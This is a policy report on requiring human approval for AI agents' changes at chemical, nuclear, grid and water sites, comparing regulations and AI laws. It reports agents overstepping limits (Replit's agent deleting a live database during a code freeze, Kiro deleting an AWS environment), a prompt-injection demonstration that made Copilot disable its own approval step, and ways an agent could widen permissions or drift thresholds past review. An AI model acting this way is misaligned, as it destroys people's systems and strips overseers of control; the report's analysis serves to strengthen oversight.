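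The US rule for chemical sites is 29 CFR 1910.119(l), which eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, reproduces in full. It applies to employers that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, so a private water company with 1,500 pounds of chlorine on site would probably be covered. Before changing its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must settle

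- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any new operating procedures
- how long the change will take or last
- who has to authorise it.

Workers whose jobs the change affects must be trained in it before the process restarts. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an equivalent one. Elsewhere it lists alarms and interlocks as process equipment, so raising an alarm threshold presumably counts as a change.

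The rule doesn't specify who must approve a change. *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, suggests that one authorised person may be enough in simple cases. For a complex change, it suggests that the operations, maintenance and safety departments all approve. Getting approval from three departments is harder than getting it from one, and they are likely to notice different things.

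eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) lets a nuclear plant make a change without NRC approval only if the change requires no amendment to the technical specifications in its licence and meets none of eight criteria. The criteria include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident analysed in the plant's safety report, the possibility of a new type of accident, and an altered design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The plant's own staff first decide whether a change needs approval. If it does, the NRC must amend the licence before the plant goes ahead. Otherwise, the plant records its reasoning in a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

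The NRC may soon give those staff more discretion. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, part of a package the NRC (2026) announced on 1 July, would let plants use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. It would also let them change some methods of analysis without NRC review if they adopt an acceptable programme for checking their models. More changes would then depend on the plant's own calculations, so the choice of who checks them would matter more.

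For the power grid, the relevant rule is NERC's CIP-010. The version in force compares each system with a recorded baseline of its software and settings. In March 2026 the federal energy regulator, FERC, approved a successor that isn't tied to a baseline. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that virtual machines (computers that exist only as software) change too often for one. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), the new version becomes compulsory in 2028, though companies can adopt it earlier.

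Under NERC's *CIP-010-5*, a company must authorise changes that alter how its cyber security controls behave, and must verify afterwards that the controls still work. On the most important systems, it must also test each change first and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. As evidence of authorisation, the standard accepts a record of the individual change or a record "authorizing systems to automate changes". A person can therefore approve software once and let it make changes from then on. That is reasonable for software that creates virtual machines from an approved template. But the wording does not seem to exclude an AI agent that decides for itself what to change, so a single approval would cover changes that nobody had foreseen.

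| | Chemical sites | Nuclear plants | Power grid (new version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 29 CFR 1910.119(l) | 10 CFR 50.59 | NERC CIP-010-5 |
| What counts as a change | Any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, except a replacement in kind | A change that affects a design function, how the plant controls it, or the analysis behind it | A change that alters how cyber security controls behave |
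| What must come first | Answers to the five points above | A written evaluation against eight criteria | Authorisation, plus a test on high-impact systems |
| Who approves | Whoever the employer's procedure names | The plant, or the NRC if a criterion applies | Whoever the company's process names, perhaps once for many automated changes |

None of these rules explicitly requires the approver to be human. The two older rules were probably written with only human approvers in mind. A company that uses AI agents should therefore require a human approver in its own procedures.

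### One relay setting, from proposal to rollback

CIP-010-5 is about cyber security, so a company could comply with it fully and still set a protective relay to trip at the wrong current. Another NERC standard, PRC-027, requires a documented process for developing relay settings, so that relays trip in the right order during a fault. Texas RE oversees the standards in most of Texas, and its *Protection System Standards* (2024) mentions peer review and automated checking programs as parts of that process. Its *Documenting Protection System Coordination Studies & Other PRC-027 Tips* also suggests a checklist that records who completed each step.

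Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI agent notices that the load on a power line now peaks at 700 amps, and the relay disconnects the line at 800. On a very hot day, demand alone could trip the relay and black out a district, even with no fault on the line. A careful company might handle the agent's proposal to fix this as follows.

1. The agent proposes raising the setting to 1,000 amps. It submits the old and new values, its reasons and the data it used. It has no means of changing the relay itself.
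2. A protection engineer who had no part in the proposal assesses it. The relay must still detect the weakest fault on the line, which produces 1,800 amps, and the company wants that current to be at least 1.5 times the setting. Since 1,800 ÷ 1,000 is 1.8, the proposal passes.
3. The engineer simulates unusual conditions with conventional grid software. When a nearby generator is out of service, the weakest fault produces only 1,350 amps. That is 1.35 times the setting, so the proposal fails. A setting of 900 amps would just pass and would still leave 200 amps above the peak load. The engineer sends the revised value through the same checks.
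4. A named manager approves 900 amps for that relay. The approval covers the exact file that the engineer tested, so nobody can substitute another.
5. A technician loads the file at one substation, with the neighbouring relays still in place as a backup. Similar lines have to wait.
6. Staff monitor the relay for an agreed period. Faults are rare, so a quiet month proves little, and they also replay recordings of past faults to see what the new setting would have done.
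7. If anything looks wrong, whoever is on shift restores the old setting. Many modern relays store several groups of settings, so this can take seconds. The manager approved this step in advance, and nobody has to find the manager at 3 a.m.

The simulation revealed the mistake here, and the manager's signature alone would not have. Another AI could run the simulation, probably faster, but there are still reasons to keep the manager. One is that people at the company may know things missing from the simulator's data, such as the owner's plan to close the nearby generator. This advantage will shrink as agents get access to more information. A more lasting reason is that the manager can refuse the proposal and has to answer to customers and the regulator for the decision, though this helps only if the manager understands the proposal well enough to refuse it.

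Existing evidence also favours letting the agent propose changes but not apply them. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that use operational tools to look things up and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations. They separate permission to draft a change from permission to apply it, and they want every level of autonomy to come with checks that the agent can't bypass. They also note that the steps towards a safe final configuration can cause trouble. If a technician updates one relay on Monday and its neighbour on Tuesday, the two might trip in the wrong order on Monday night.

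### What happens if nobody answers

A veto can either stop a change until someone approves it (a *blocking* veto) or let the change through unless someone objects before a deadline (a *lapsing* veto, like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). If an agent proposes 200 structural changes a year and the reviewer misses the deadline for 5% of them, a lapsing veto lets ten changes that nobody has read take effect and stay in force, while a blocking veto delays those ten changes.

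Reviewers are most likely to miss a deadline during a storm or an outage, when a bad change would do the most damage. An intruder who had taken control of the agent could also submit a change on a Friday evening and wait for the deadline to pass.

Under a control in NIST's security catalogue, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, software documents each proposed change, notifies the people who can approve it, and blocks the change until they do. If nobody answers, the software highlights the proposal as overdue and the change stays blocked.

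Blocking a change leaves the old setting in place, even if it is dangerous. In the relay example, a week's delay might include the very hot day. The company can name a deputy to approve changes when the manager is away, and it can move some load to another line in the meantime, which is an operational action. Managers may also delay proposals because people rarely get blamed for a change that didn't happen. If the company logs how long each proposal waits and why proposals are refused, it can at least see whether this is happening.

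Anyone on shift should be able to suspend an agent's access immediately, without prior approval, and explain later, provided the plant can run without the agent. This exemption should not cover every change that makes a limit stricter. For example, a relay set to trip at a lower current may cut off customers during normal demand.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the water company requires approval only for changes of more than 5% to an alarm threshold. An agent that raises the threshold by 2% a week will double it in 35 weeks without ever needing approval. The agent might make each increase to get rid of a few false alarms, without trying to evade the rule.

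The nuclear rule deals with part of this problem by requiring each new evaluation to start from the safety report as modified by earlier changes. But this also means that each change's allowance is measured from a new starting point. Under industry guidance that the NRC accepts, a change may generally use up to a tenth of the remaining gap between the radiation dose calculated for an accident and the regulatory limit. Ten such changes could in principle leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original gap without the NRC approving any of them, though the dose would stay below the limit.

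A better rule compares each proposal with the last value that a person fully reviewed. The 2% increases would then need approval in the third week, when the total passes 6%. This rule still misses combinations of different changes. An agent could raise the alarm threshold a little, lengthen the delay before the alarm sounds, and send the alert to a less busy screen. Each change looks minor, but together they might leave operators an hour less to respond. No formula will reliably add up these effects, so someone has to review the whole arrangement periodically.

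A good record on earlier steps can also mislead, as with the lowered risk rating at Rogers. An automatic rule that relaxes review after a run of successes would repeat this mistake unless it required the next change to be similar to the earlier ones.

### A new model in the same job

After a company reviews an agent's permissions, its supplier might replace the underlying model. The agent may then behave differently, even though its limits and logins haven't changed. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, GPT-5-mini acted without asking for help at a much lower accuracy than GPT-5-nano did. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would therefore make an agent ask for help much less often, even with the same instructions.

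A supplier would have trouble showing that a new version of a language model is a replacement in kind, and so exempt from the chemical-safety rule. An engineer can show that a new valve is equivalent to the old one by checking it against the design specification, but no specification for a language model describes how it will respond to every situation at a plant. Higher benchmark scores don't make the new version equivalent either, since a more capable model may take actions that the old one never tried.

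NERC lists software updates as an example of a change that may need authorisation, and requires companies to verify, where they can, that an update comes from its stated source and is intact. This check protects against forged updates but doesn't show how a genuine update will behave. If the model runs in the supplier's data centre, the grid company doesn't install the update and may not learn of it.

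The contract with the supplier should fix the model version and require notice before it changes. When a new version arrives, the company can run it and the old one on recorded cases, examine where they disagree, and limit the new version to giving advice until someone approves it. New instructions, tools or reference documents can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new model, so they need the same treatment. These checks are a nuisance when suppliers release models every few months, and a company may sensibly skip some releases unless the old version has a serious security flaw.

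### Replit, Kiro and agents with too much access

Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze he had declared. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The freeze was only an instruction, and the software didn't enforce it. Besides separating test databases from live ones, Replit's chief executive promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making them, and pointed out that Replit kept backups. The separation is the most important of these measures because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, even if it loses track of its instructions.

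The case of Amazon's coding tool Kiro is more disputed. The *Financial Times* reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that Kiro had played a part in an interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the interruption lasted 13 hours in mid-December 2025 and that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one of them saying that engineers let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". The agent reportedly decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

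Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The *Financial Times* had reported at least two outages linked to AI tools, whereas Amazon acknowledged one limited disruption, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

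Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a small outlet's retelling, says that significant changes normally needed approval from several people. Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, inherited an engineer's excessive permissions, so its action didn't trigger that requirement. If this is right, the decisive event was the grant of access. That was a structural change, but nobody seems to have reviewed it as one.

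Engineers usually hesitate before deleting a live system, and a company's access controls may depend on that hesitation. So although Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, that is a weak defence of giving those permissions to an agent. Amazon seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since its safeguards after the incident included mandatory peer review.

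Amazon had a second dispute with the newspaper in 2026, over a report suggesting that AI-written code had caused several outages on its shopping site. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. It said its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. Outside readers can't settle who is right without the internal reports. But even by Amazon's account, the company needed a better limit on how far one change could spread, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

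An agent may also be able to widen its own permissions. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, edit a settings file so that it stopped asking before it ran commands. Copilot had permission to edit files, including the one that contained the rule that it had to ask. Microsoft fixed the flaw that August.

Requiring approval before an agent edits its own permissions isn't enough, because the edit could remove the approval step. The permissions should be stored where the agent can't write to them, and only a person using a separate account should be able to change them. The agent can still request more access. The company should also check for indirect routes, since an agent that can't change its own permissions might still be able to create a new account, edit the program that assigns permissions, or pass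 a task to a second agent with broader permissions.

### Is a veto too slow for urgent security fixes?

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and many feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before websites installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

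A veto doesn't have to take a week, though anyone who had to wait that long for a committee that October would have had a fair complaint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unpatched server has a 2% chance of being attacked each day, that an untested patch has a 1% chance of breaking the server, and that either event does equal harm. An hour of testing and approval adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the risk of attack. If it catches half of the bad patches, it cuts the risk of breakage by 0.5 points, so it is worth doing. A week of review prevents little more breakage and adds about 13 points to the risk of attack.

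Human approval is often a small part of the delay in changing a critical system. American grid companies have 35 days to assess a new security patch, then another 35 to install it or plan some other protection. Much of that time goes on testing and on waiting until the equipment can safely stop. To move faster, a company could keep a test system ready and have an approver on call at all hours. Under CIP-010-5, a company may skip the advance test in exceptional circumstances, such as emergencies, but must still authorise the change.

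Skipping every check can also do more harm than the attack an update is meant to stop. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The update was meant to help detect new threats, so speed seemed important, and CrowdStrike released it to all its customers at once. It now releases such updates in stages. Starting with 1% of customers and waiting an hour would probably have spared nearly all the rest.

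The BBC and Wikimedia did something quick and reversible while the slower work went on. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, propose a formal version of this for AI systems that defend power grids. The operator declares in advance an "autonomy envelope", which has four parts:

- actions that the system may take without approval, such as isolating part of a computer network or blocking suspicious traffic
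- equipment that it may not alter, including protective relays and the safety logic in controllers
- a time limit, after which an action ends unless a person renews it
- a safe state to fall back on if its sensors fail or its confidence drops.

The system must also involve a person, or restrict itself, if its confidence is too low, an action goes on too long, the estimated risk is too high, or the effects on other organisations are too large. In one example, a defence system at a substation detects apparently malicious commands sent to the relays. It can cut off the affected part of the network within milliseconds, but it can't change a relay's settings without human authorisation.

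The time limit prevents an emergency block from becoming permanent by neglect. If every engineer is busy, the block expires and the network returns to its approved state. But the expiry can let the attacker back in, so an operator would need to choose the period carefully and make renewing a block much easier than approving a new setting.

The paper overstates the case for millisecond responses. The attackers in Ukraine had been inside the companies' networks for months before they opened the breakers, and even the final stage took minutes. Relays already handle electrical faults at machine speed. Quick isolation can also cause harm, since cutting off a substation's network may leave the control room unable to see what is happening there. The proposal is a framework with one imagined scenario, and Yazdinejad and colleagues report no trial of it. One of its triggers is the system's own confidence,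 which can be high even when the system is wrong.

They also include an exception that lets the system alter protected equipment on "emergency authority", but don't specify who holds that authority. An agent that is under attack or has been deceived by an attacker will probably conclude that there is an emergency. The operator should decide in advance who can declare one and make sure that the agent can't.

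## What do laws and official guidance require?

A careful company would voluntarily adopt most of the safeguards described so far, such as a fence around the agent or a named manager who approves each relay setting, but AI laws require much less. Breaking a binding law can lead to a fine or a court order, whereas voluntary guidance only describes what officials consider good practice, and a political statement may create no duties. As of December 2026, none of the AI laws below requires a person to approve an agent's actions at a power or water plant. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some of these systems from December 2027. Consumer law and the older rules on changing equipment already apply, whether or not a system uses AI.

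### Which infrastructure AI counts as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and its second point, on critical infrastructure, covers AI intended as a safety component in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The list doesn't include shopping agents, and AI at a water plant falls under the second point only if it is intended as a safety component.

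The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the act, changed the definition of that term. A component now qualifies if either

- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or
- its failure or malfunction would endanger them.

The *provider*, roughly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, determines the intended purpose. The amendments exempt AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation and convenience, but a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. If intended purpose were the only test, a supplier could avoid the rules by marketing a chlorine agent as an efficiency tool.

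An agent that sets chlorine levels is therefore probably high-risk, since a wrong dose can make people ill. Software that finds the right page in a maintenance manual probably isn't. Software that saves electricity by slowing the pumps at night is harder to classify. Its purpose is to save money, but if it lets the pressure drop too far, dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes.

The original act's preamble makes this less clear. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A grid company could argue that an AI system balancing supply and demand is necessary for the grid to function, so it isn't a safety component. The new wording about failure weakens that argument, but the old preamble remains.

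Annex III systems are also exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human decision. An agent that sorts requests for power-line outages before human reviewers read them might qualify. The provider makes this assessment itself, but it must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment.

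The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to help determine which AI systems are high-risk, and they include practical examples. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

A water company can also become a provider unintentionally. If it connects a general-purpose agent to its chlorine controls, it turns that agent into a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. Under the amendments, the original supplier must then share technical documentation and known weaknesses, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An AI company could do that with one sentence in its terms of use, and the water company would then have to show that a model it can't inspect is safe. The water company should therefore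 check the terms for such an exclusion before connecting the agent.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 deals with human oversight, and the 2026 amendments left it alone. The text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
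- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

activeMind.legal, a law firm's site, reproduces the wording of the last four. They are powers to watch and intervene, which is supervision and not prior approval. They apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and the oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Article 14 therefore doesn't forbid automatic operation. An agent could change a chlorine setting every five minutes without asking, provided that a suitable person can follow what it does and stop it.

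The act does require prior approval in one case, when an AI system identifies someone remotely, for example from a camera image of their face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The EU's legislators wrote no such rule for electricity, so a court would probably conclude that AI in a power grid doesn't need approval for each action.

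Reaching a "safe state" can take more than stopping the agent, because its last setting stays in place and the water may still be unsafe. The article refers to the AI system, so a supplier might argue that halting the software is enough. A water company should insist that the stop button also return the pump to an approved setting.

The act requires companies that use high-risk AI (*deployers*) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers and deployers that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

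### When the EU's rules start to apply

The rules for high-risk AI were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the delay for a broad pause in regulation, but Article 14, which requires human oversight, will apply to a power company's agent 16 months later than planned.

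Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. The rules cover a system already on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a supplier starts selling a grid agent in November 2027, it can keep selling copies of the same type and model after the deadline, and none of them has to comply with Article 14 as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, and these may include systems at some publicly owned water companies.

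The scope of the exemption depends largely on whether a new language model counts as a significant change. If it does, most agents will lose their exemption within months, because suppliers replace models often. If it doesn't, an agent could acquire abilities that nobody imagined in 2027 and still be exempt. The first reading seems better, given how much a new model can change an agent's behaviour, but it would give companies a reason to keep an old model with known flaws.

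### Decisions about individual people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

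This article has little to do with chlorine dosing, which isn't a decision about a particular person. But it could apply if a power company let an agent disconnect households that hadn't paid their bills. Having an employee click "yes" on each disconnection might not exempt the company, because European data-protection authorities have advised that human review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An agent's recommendation that an employee nearly always follows might be treated the same way.

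Article 22 of the GDPR may become less strict. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it so that companies could more easily tell when they may automate a decision. Britain has already loosened its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, except for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

China has a similar rule. Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests. They can also refuse a decision made only by automated means. China's 2023 measures on generative AI are binding too, but they mainly concern content. They exclude AI that a company uses without offering a service to the public, so they would cover a chatbot on a power company's website but probably not an AI agent in its control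 room.

### Montana's missing off switch

Montana has a law specifically about AI that controls infrastructure, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which the governor signed on 16 April 2025. As introduced, Senate Bill 212 would have required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control of their infrastructure and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Legislators later removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The Montana Free Press' bill tracker page, *Senate Bill 212* (2025), still describes the bill as requiring shutdowns, so anyone who reads only the title will think the law is much stricter than it is.

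The remaining duty in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) is to write a risk management policy. The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The operator must develop it "after deploying the system", but the act sets no deadline or penalty. A water company could therefore connect an agent to its chlorine pumps before considering the risks.

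Even this duty applies only if the AI makes a "consequential decision", a term the act doesn't define, or is a substantial factor in making one. It excludes AI that does narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, much as the EU's exemption does.

Most of the act restricts the government. State and local bodies may limit people's lawful use of computing only where the limit is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. One such interest listed in the act is making sure that AI-controlled infrastructure has a risk policy. A Montana agency that wanted to require human approval at private water plants might have to prove in court that no less restrictive rule would work. The act may therefore have made stricter rules harder to adopt.

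Other states have considered similar bills, including New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. New Hampshire's 2026 bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026). ALEC, a conservative group that drafts model bills for states, also counts risk policies for AI-controlled infrastructure as a compelling interest in its *Right to Compute Act*.

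### California's two attempts

California's legislators tried to go much further. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 833 started in 2025 as a statement of intent to ban AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure. McNerney then replaced the ban with a requirement for human approval. Under the latest draft in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), a person would have to monitor the AI in real time and approve "any plan or action" before the system carried it out. The bill covered only state agencies, such as the department that runs California's main aqueducts, not private utilities. McNerney's office called these requirements "commonsense safeguards" in *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*.

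Taken literally, the approval rule would have been unworkable for an AI system that replaced a fast pump controller. The latest draft therefore let an agency's oversight staff replace approval with periodic review if they found approval "substantially disruptive". That exception would have covered the pump controller. But the bill didn't define the phrase, and approval always causes some disruption, so an agency that simply found approvals inconvenient might have used the exception too.

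The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0 in June 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB833*, 2025). The bill then stalled in the Assembly, where a committee permanently blocked it on 13 August 2026.

By then McNerney had tried again with SB 1011, a bill for power and gas companies, as DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*. Its first version would have required that qualified staff be able to override an automated system's decisions, and that humans review and approve some uses, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026). By late April the bill had become more flexible. Under the version described in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1011* (2026), the state's utilities commission would write the standards and could prohibit a particular AI model. But McNerney had the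 bill moved to the inactive file on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). The two-year legislative session has since ended, so a third attempt would need a new bill.

### What six cyber agencies advise about agents

The most detailed official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two American agencies and one each from Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The advice is voluntary and mainly covers computer security, whereas CISA's December 2025 guidance covers physical equipment.

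The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. This rules out a design in which the agent asks only when it is uncertain, because those actions need approval however confident the agent is. The agencies also recommend that an agent stop and ask for help in other cases when a situation is uncertain.

The agencies say high-impact actions, such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records, should always need prior approval. They also want any request to delete logs put on hold until a person has reviewed it. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security patches, and a malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow both, which destroys some of the evidence of an attack.

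Autonomy should also grow in stages. A company starts an agent on clearly defined, low-risk tasks, widens its access as people learn its limits, and takes access away after failures. The agencies don't specify how long each stage should last or how good a record the agent needs to advance.

In their introduction, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that high-impact actions need approval, since agents limited to such tasks would rarely have a high-impact action to submit. The rule may be meant for agents that stray from their tasks or for companies that ignore the advice. Many companies probably will ignore it, since the agencies report that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* adds that most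 organisations give agents far more access than they can safely monitor.

The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and adding a human approver when the stakes are high. Having several agents approve an action adds little if they all run on the same model. The agencies' advice to stop and ask would also be dangerous in a case like the live cable in the street.

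### Singapore and China's voluntary frameworks

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and applies to businesses in general. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve actions, particularly high-stakes or irreversible ones. It also recommends regularly checking that human oversight works, which companies can do without an agreed definition of "effective" oversight.

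China's main voluntary document is version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), from a national standards committee. It treats loss of human control as a risk and includes ultimate human control among its principles, but leaves companies to work out how to apply that principle to specific equipment, such as a valve or switch.

### What political leaders have said

National leaders discussed human control of AI in November 2026, but this did not change what a power company may do. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, among other things. Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen earlier that month, but the two sides described the talks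 differently. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

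### The rules side by side

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Setting | Human role | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding law** | | | | |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI; deployers have related duties | Safety components in energy, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure, among other uses | Supervision, with the power to override and stop | From 2 December 2027 |
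| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that handle personal data under EU law | Significant decisions about individuals | A person takes a real part in the decision, with exceptions | May 2018 |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Organisations that handle personal data under Chinese law | Major decisions about individuals | The individual can refuse a fully automated decision | November 2021 |
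| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure | Critical infrastructure facilities | None; the operator writes a risk policy | April 2025 |
| **Bills that failed** | | | | |
| California SB 833 | Would have bound state agencies | Critical infrastructure | Prior approval, or periodic review if approval is too disruptive | Never |
| California SB 1011, first version | Would have bound power and gas companies | Utility operations | Staff override, and approval in some cases | Never |
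| **Voluntary guidance** | | | | |
| Six cyber agencies | Nobody | AI agents in any organisation | Prior approval of high-impact actions | May 2026 |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody | AI agents in businesses | Approval at set checkpoints | January 2026 |
| China's framework, version 2.0 | Nobody | AI in general | Ultimate human control | September 2025 |
| **Political statements** | | | | |
| Burnham's call | Nobody | AI in general | Humans always keep control | November 2026 |
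| Accounts of the Shenzhen talks | Nobody | AI in general; military decisions, in Bessent's account | Human control or involvement | November 2026 |

### How much oversight is "effective"?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in INNOQ's online edition, requires that the AI systems it covers can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". It lists what those people must be able to do, but not how often they must succeed. Suppose that at two plants, water spends 30 minutes in a tank after an AI agent doses it and before it leaves the plant. At the first, an operator checks the readings once an hour, so about half of the agent's wrong settings will reach customers before anyone looks. At the second, the operator checks every 20 minutes, which always leaves at least 10 minutes to act. Both plants could have the same screen, training and stop button, and a supplier could plausibly claim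 that both meet Article 14.

European standards bodies may eventually settle some of this. Providers that follow the official technical standards will generally be presumed to comply with the act, so a standard could in practice determine what "effective" means. But those standards are late, which is one reason for the new deadline.

The duty to make people aware of automation bias is even vaguer, and *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper, questions how anyone could enforce it. A provider can add a warning to the manual, and a supervisor can read it and go on approving everything. The paper also argues that the act concentrates on providers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the deployer decides how many screens one person has to watch. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains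 that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". A law that requires oversight without a way to measure it may encourage that mistake.

### What counts as "high impact"?

The six agencies advise companies to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. These factors are sensible, but the agencies give no thresholds, and their examples all happen on computers. So a grid company has to decide for itself whether opening a switch is high-impact.

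Suppose one company requires approval for any action that could cut off more than 1,000 customers, and another sets the limit at 50,000. Both could say they follow the guidance. At the second company, an agent could cut off 40,000 customers on Monday and another 40,000 on Tuesday without approval. A better threshold would count everyone affected by the agent's actions over a period, including people who aren't the company's customers.

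If a company scores risk by multiplying a disaster's impact by its probability, a very unlikely disaster can get only a moderate score, and the probability is often a guess. A safer rule would classify an action as high-impact if it could cause certain outcomes, such as unsafe drinking water, however unlikely they seem.

### Flexible standards or fixed limits?

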